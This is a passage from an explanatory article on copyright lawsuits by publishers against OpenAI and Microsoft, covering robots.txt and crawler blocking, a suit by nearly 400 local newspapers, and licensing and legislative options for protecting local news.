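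The finding is still believable because OpenAI now tells website owners that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, on the grounds that a person asked for the page. It previously said that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, and PPC Land noticed when OpenAI removed that wording. The change doesn't affect what OpenAI promised in 2023, when the Times was deciding what to do, but it undermines the claim in OpenAI's September motion that publishers can use robots.txt to opt out of visits from Browse. The motion also mentions server-level blocks, which publishers can still use.

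Server-level blocks work only against software that the publisher can recognize. The publishers allege that Microsoft ran a secret crawler for OpenAI. If that is true, they could not have blocked it by name. PayAuthors also reports the publishers' claim that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that paywalled content should be licensed. That testimony would help the publishers argue that a paywall is itself an objection, whatever the site's robots.txt file says.

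In future disputes, a publisher that did nothing may have refused the crawlers by default. In September 2026 Cloudflare planned to start blocking training crawlers and user-triggered bots by default on pages with advertisements, for websites newly using its service. On October 30, the day the Alliance filed its brief, OpenAI promised to support a shared robots.txt signal for several AI companies, according to Search Engine World. Publishers would no longer have to name every crawler, but the signal covers only training.

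### What it costs to refuse

A successful block may also reduce a publisher's audience. OpenAI leaves sites that block OAI-SearchBot out of ChatGPT's search answers, although they can still appear as plain links. Zhao and Berman estimate that newspapers lost visits after blocking AI crawlers, though the effect faded.

Blocking can also affect which sources a chatbot uses instead, according to Sam Michelson, the head of Five Blocks. In Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions*, he discussed his firm's study of 44 news sites and eight AI engines, and said that blocking doesn't always have the effect publishers expect. His firm manages clients' online reputations, so it benefits when publishers worry about how they appear in AI answers. Still, if the newspaper blocks ChatGPT, a resident's question about the library might get an answer based on a neighbor's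 mistaken post.

Some publishers have gone further and blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, to keep AI companies from using its copies. Lozo (2026) reports in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that this threatens the public record of the web. Readers and future historians may then lose access to archived articles because of a dispute with OpenAI.

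Meta has asked for permission in a way that is much harder to refuse. In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (October 22, 2026), the News/Media Alliance objected to new terms for businesses that use Facebook and Instagram. As the Alliance reads them, a publisher that keeps using its business account agrees to let Meta crawl its website, and one that objects has to stop using Meta's products for business. Losing their audience on Facebook and Instagram would be very expensive for many publishers.

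Publishers had little to lose by blocking ChatGPT-User in 2023, because ChatGPT was sending them few readers and the block did not affect their Google results. Fear of losing readers is therefore a weak explanation for the Times's delay, and the publishers would do better to rely on what they told OpenAI at the time.

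## Local newspapers and the call for a firewall

A newspaper with three employees has little time to keep up with AI crawlers. The National Newspaper Association (NNA), which has represented community newspapers since 1885, reportedly called in November 2026 for a "firewall" to protect local news. There is no reliable confirmation of who made the call, whom it addressed or what the firewall would be. The NNA did sign the Alliance's October brief, so it supports the publishers on both training and answering from retrieved articles.

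In computing, a firewall is a system that lets some network traffic through and blocks the rest. The NNA might have meant such a system, or it might have meant a law or a duty to buy licenses, so none of the measures discussed below should count as the NNA's own proposal.

### Why small papers are in a different position

Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), which began the June lawsuit over nearly 400 local newspapers, gives the size of almost every publisher involved. Of the 34 that state how many people they employ, half have 51 or fewer. CherryRoad Media runs about 102 outlets in 19 states with about 300 employees, or fewer than three per outlet. The Rye Record, in the suburbs of New York City, has a staff of three, who also produce two newsletters and a podcast. Ogden Newspapers is much larger, with about 1,400 employees.

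Few of these companies could afford to sue alone. The Times has spent over $28 million on its case, according to Bothell Reporter's *Local newspapers AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026). That would pay three people $80,000 a year for more than a century. PYMNTS's *AI Copyright Fight Expands as Regional Newspapers Target OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported in September that two regional papers, the Seattle Times and Newsday, had also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, but both are much bigger than a typical weekly.

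Small papers also have little bargaining power. The Alliance's president, Coffey (2024), told senators in written answers that individual publishers "cannot effectively challenge the terms" that Google and Meta offered them, and that generative AI made the problem worse. OpenAI loses almost nothing when a weekly withholds its articles from ChatGPT, because very few ChatGPT users will ask about the town it covers.

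The weekly may be the only source for the people who do ask. R Street Institute's *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that 212 US counties have no locally based news source and another 1,525 have only one. If the Elm Street library is in one of those 1,525 counties, a chatbot can't combine several reports of the council vote, so it is more likely to paraphrase the newspaper's story closely enough to infringe.

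### The suit by nearly 400 newspapers

The 35 publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft on June 24, 2026, in the Manhattan federal court where Stein sits. Their papers cover 33 states. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026. Constantin (2026), in *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI*, called the suit the largest copyright case the local press had brought.

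The complaint has two counts of copyright infringement, although Constantin and Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* (2026) both report three. Only five of the 35 publishers bring these counts. A US publisher ordinarily has to register its copyright before it can sue for infringement, and these five list registered works. The third count is for removing copyright notices, a claim that doesn't require registration. All 35 publishers bring it, but only against OpenAI. The other 30 publishers therefore have no claim against Microsoft, although the complaint alleges that Copilot takes their content.

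This greatly reduces what the infringement claims cover. The publishers' consultant looked for their websites in C4, a public dataset made from a 2019 copy of part of Common Crawl's archive, and found more than 115 million tokens from them. By the complaint's figures, the five publishers with infringement claims account for only about 6 percent of that text. Ogden accounts for more than half, but it sues only over the notices. One of the five, the publisher of the Santa Fe New Mexican, has 334 tokens in C4, or perhaps 260 words, although the consultant found more of its text in another dataset. C4 is only a rough guide to what OpenAI used, because OpenAI filtered Common Crawl's archive in its own way.

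For most of these publishers, the case depends on the notices. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed them when it built the training data for GPT-2, an early model. OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and ran them through two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract a page's main text. Dragnet's creators wrote that it separates the main content from menus, advertising and copyright notices. The publishers allege that OpenAI chose these programs to hide where the text came from.

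A more innocent explanation is that a developer who wants a model to learn from articles has good reason to remove everything around them, including menus and the copyright notice at the bottom of a page. OpenAI is liable under the statute only if it removed the notices intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would enable or conceal infringement. If Stein decides that training is fair use, there will be much less infringement to conceal. OpenAI has also asked him to reject the News Plaintiffs' claim about notices. If he does, that could badly damage the only claim that 30 of the local publishers have.

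The complaint states that similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft have survived motions to dismiss "largely intact", but it leaves out an important exception. In November 2024 Judge McMahon dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet that relied entirely on the removal of notices, because the sites had not shown that the removal caused them concrete harm. Another judge in the same court let The Intercept continue with a similar claim, so the local publishers may still succeed.

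The publishers allege that ChatGPT retrieves their current articles and repeats them, often word for word or in close paraphrase. But the complaint includes no example of ChatGPT or Copilot doing this with any of their newspapers. It relies on tests by the Times and other publishers, and alleges that OpenAI has since withdrawn the versions that failed those tests. The publishers could easily have tested the current products on last week's council stories. They also give no figures for the readers or revenue they say they have lost.

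Microsoft told the Bothell Reporter that the claims lack merit and that AI tools "are not a substitute for the vital role" of journalists and local news organizations. Copilot does not replace reporting, such as covering council meetings, but the fourth fair use factor concerns whether its answer can substitute for the newspaper's article.

### The two briefs about local news

Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public policies to support community journalism, and several other groups made the local press's case to Stein in a joint brief on October 30. The other groups include Local Independent Online News Publishers, the National Association of Hispanic Publications, the Solutions Journalism Network, AAN Publishers, the Institute for Rural Journalism and Community Issues, and the NewsGuild, a journalists' union. The NewsGuild's support is notable because unions often disagree about AI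 with the owners they bargain with.

Rebuild Local News had already told the Senate Commerce Committee, in February 2026, what towns lose along with their newspapers. Its testimony cited research that 70 percent of voters could name their mayor in 1966 but only 40 percent could in 2016, and that communities with less local news have lower voting rates. These findings are a good reason to care about local newspapers but weak evidence against OpenAI, which released ChatGPT six years after the later survey. Stein would need to know how much chatbots have worsened an existing decline.

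America's Newspapers, a trade association, also filed a brief about the stakes for local papers, Editor and Publisher reported. However, the association strongly supported the White House's proposals for AI legislation in the spring, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Framework would protect news organizations from artificial intelligence* (2026). By September the same administration was supporting OpenAI in court on the issue of AI training.

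### Whether a win for the Times could hurt local papers

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, argues in a commentary by Spence Purnell that local papers have more to fear from a victory for the Times than from a defeat. Its main reasons are that license fees would go mostly to the largest publishers and that licensing would make the AI tools small newsrooms use more expensive and less capable.

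Purnell takes the first point from the Justice Department's September filing, which warned that fees "would disproportionately benefit legacy media outlets" because those outlets have published so much. The local publishers' own figures support this. If OpenAI paid the 35 of them $1 million in proportion to their tokens in C4, Ogden would get more than $500,000 and the Rye Record roughly $1,000.

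Most deals so far have also been with large publishers. Microsoft's first partners for its Publisher Content Marketplace were the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc., according to Columbia Journalism Review. Axios has disclosed a deal with OpenAI that mostly pays for expanding its local coverage, but Axios is a national company, and its new local reporters may compete with existing local papers.

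Even so, $1,000 is more than the Rye Record would get if OpenAI owed nothing. Purnell's first point shows that licensing would be unequal, not that it would harm small papers. Licensing could harm them indirectly, since the Times competes with them for what he calls the "single news subscription most people will ever buy". But Amazon's reported payments are small compared with the Times's other income, so license fees alone are unlikely to make the paper a much stronger competitor.

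Purnell's second argument is that AI tools for newsrooms make it cheaper to cover a school board, which is "exactly what a two-person newsroom needs". The Lenfest Institute for Journalism runs a $10 million program that pays for AI specialists in local newsrooms, and other funders have supported software for searching public records and chatbots that answer readers' questions from a newspaper's own archive.

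They may well help, but licensing would have to raise prices enormously to make them unaffordable. Even if license fees multiplied the cost of generating the 500-word article in the News Plaintiffs' example by ten, it would be only about 7 cents. The publishers' claim about retrieval wouldn't affect the archive chatbots, because a newspaper doesn't need anyone's permission to retrieve its own articles.

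How useful the tools are is also unclear. Columbia Journalism Review interviewed a journalist and union steward at the newspaper chain McClatchy who was pleased when AI compiled a guest list for her but had "not found a whole lot that's super useful". One journalist's experience doesn't settle the question. McClatchy was also cutting staff while it introduced AI, and cheaper tools will produce more local reporting only if publishers spend the savings on reporters.

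Purnell's warning about destruction is more serious. The Times has asked for the destruction of models and training data that contain its articles, and he says this could take away systems that local newsrooms already depend on. Stein is deciding liability first, and he could award money instead. The local publishers have themselves asked for a similar order, which would remove their registered works from all GPT models. Removing what a trained model has learned from an article is much harder than deleting the article from a dataset, so such an order could require retraining.

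The Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, sees the interests of the Times and other newsrooms as much more closely aligned. He argues in *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms* that AI companies are trying to dismantle the rights that give publishers control over their work, and are using that work to build "replacement products". Small papers do have the same copyright protection as the Times, but they are much less able to enforce it, so a victory for the Times would give them a right that many could not afford to use.

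License fees also might not reach reporters. The blog post *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* points out that the deals are between companies, and that journalists benefit mainly if the money keeps their employers in business.

Purnell's argument is mostly about training, where one town's newspaper contributes very little. Retrieval should favor small papers more, because payment could depend on how often their articles are used. But the amounts might still be tiny. If 1,000 residents asked ChatGPT about the library and OpenAI paid two cents for each answer, the newspaper would earn $20, which isn't enough to pay a reporter to cover the meeting.

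### What could do a firewall's work

Four measures could give local papers some of the protection that the word "firewall" suggests.

| Measure | Who must act | What it would stop | Cost to a small paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Stein, and probably the Second Circuit on appeal | Unlicensed copying of the works in the case, and perhaps similar copying by companies that fear a lawsuit | Nothing while others sue, then registration fees and a lawyer to enforce its own rights |
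| Law on AI crawlers | Congress | Whatever crawling it forbids, even if a judge would consider the copying fair use | Little if a government agency enforces it, much more if the paper has to sue |
| Collective licensing | Publishers, and AI companies that are willing or obliged to pay | No copying, but companies would pay for it | Paperwork, a share of the fees and less say over the price |
| Technical blocking | The paper or the company that hosts its website | Requests from crawlers that the server recognizes | Staff time, and possibly some readers |

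A court ruling would help the Rye Record only indirectly. It isn't one of the News Plaintiffs, so it could not collect their damages, and judges elsewhere would not have to follow Judge Stein. It also hasn't claimed any registered works. In 2024 the Copyright Office began letting news websites register a month of updates with one $95 application, which comes to $1,140 a year for a site that files every month. Registering now would do little about past copying, because a publisher can ordinarily collect statutory damages only for works it registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Still, cheap registration may be the most useful precaution for small papers, however Judge Stein rules.

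Congress could go further than a court. State laws on crawlers could fail for the same reason as the Times's misappropriation claims, but a federal law would not. It could require AI crawlers to identify themselves and obey robots.txt, and it could protect newspapers that have never registered a copyright. It would regulate how companies collect articles, so everyone would remain free to repeat the facts in them. But a badly written law could stop search engines and archives that newspapers want to allow.

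Early in 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group for online advertising, began a new push for legislation on scraping, according to Aspen Digital (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let copyright owners sue companies that train AI on their works without consent. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced.

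Collective licensing is the best answer to small papers' lack of bargaining power, but competitors who agree on a price and refuse to sell for less may violate antitrust law. In proposals that America's Newspapers supported, the White House suggested that Congress let copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without that risk, and that the courts decide whether AI companies need licenses at all. If Stein finds that they don't, publishers who negotiate together could still have little to sell except access.

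The publishers would also have to agree on how to divide the money. An equal split of the hypothetical $1 million would give each of the 35 about $28,600. That would greatly increase the Rye Record's share, but Ogden would have little reason to accept it. A guaranteed minimum for every paper, with the rest divided by use, might satisfy both. That arrangement would answer much of Purnell's objection without changing copyright law.

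Technical blocking is the closest of the four to a literal firewall, and a paper can start without waiting for others. Many local papers rent their websites from specialist suppliers such as BLOX Digital, so one supplier could block known crawlers for hundreds of papers at once and keep the list of crawlers current. Blocking could not stop crawlers that disguise themselves, and it could not remove copies on other sites.

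Community papers could also hold stories for print, which many of them still depend on. The NNA's Max Heath Postal Institute teaches publishers how to make money from their mailing permits. If a weekly saved the library story for Thursday's printed edition, ChatGPT couldn't retrieve it before then, but residents couldn't read it on Wednesday morning either.
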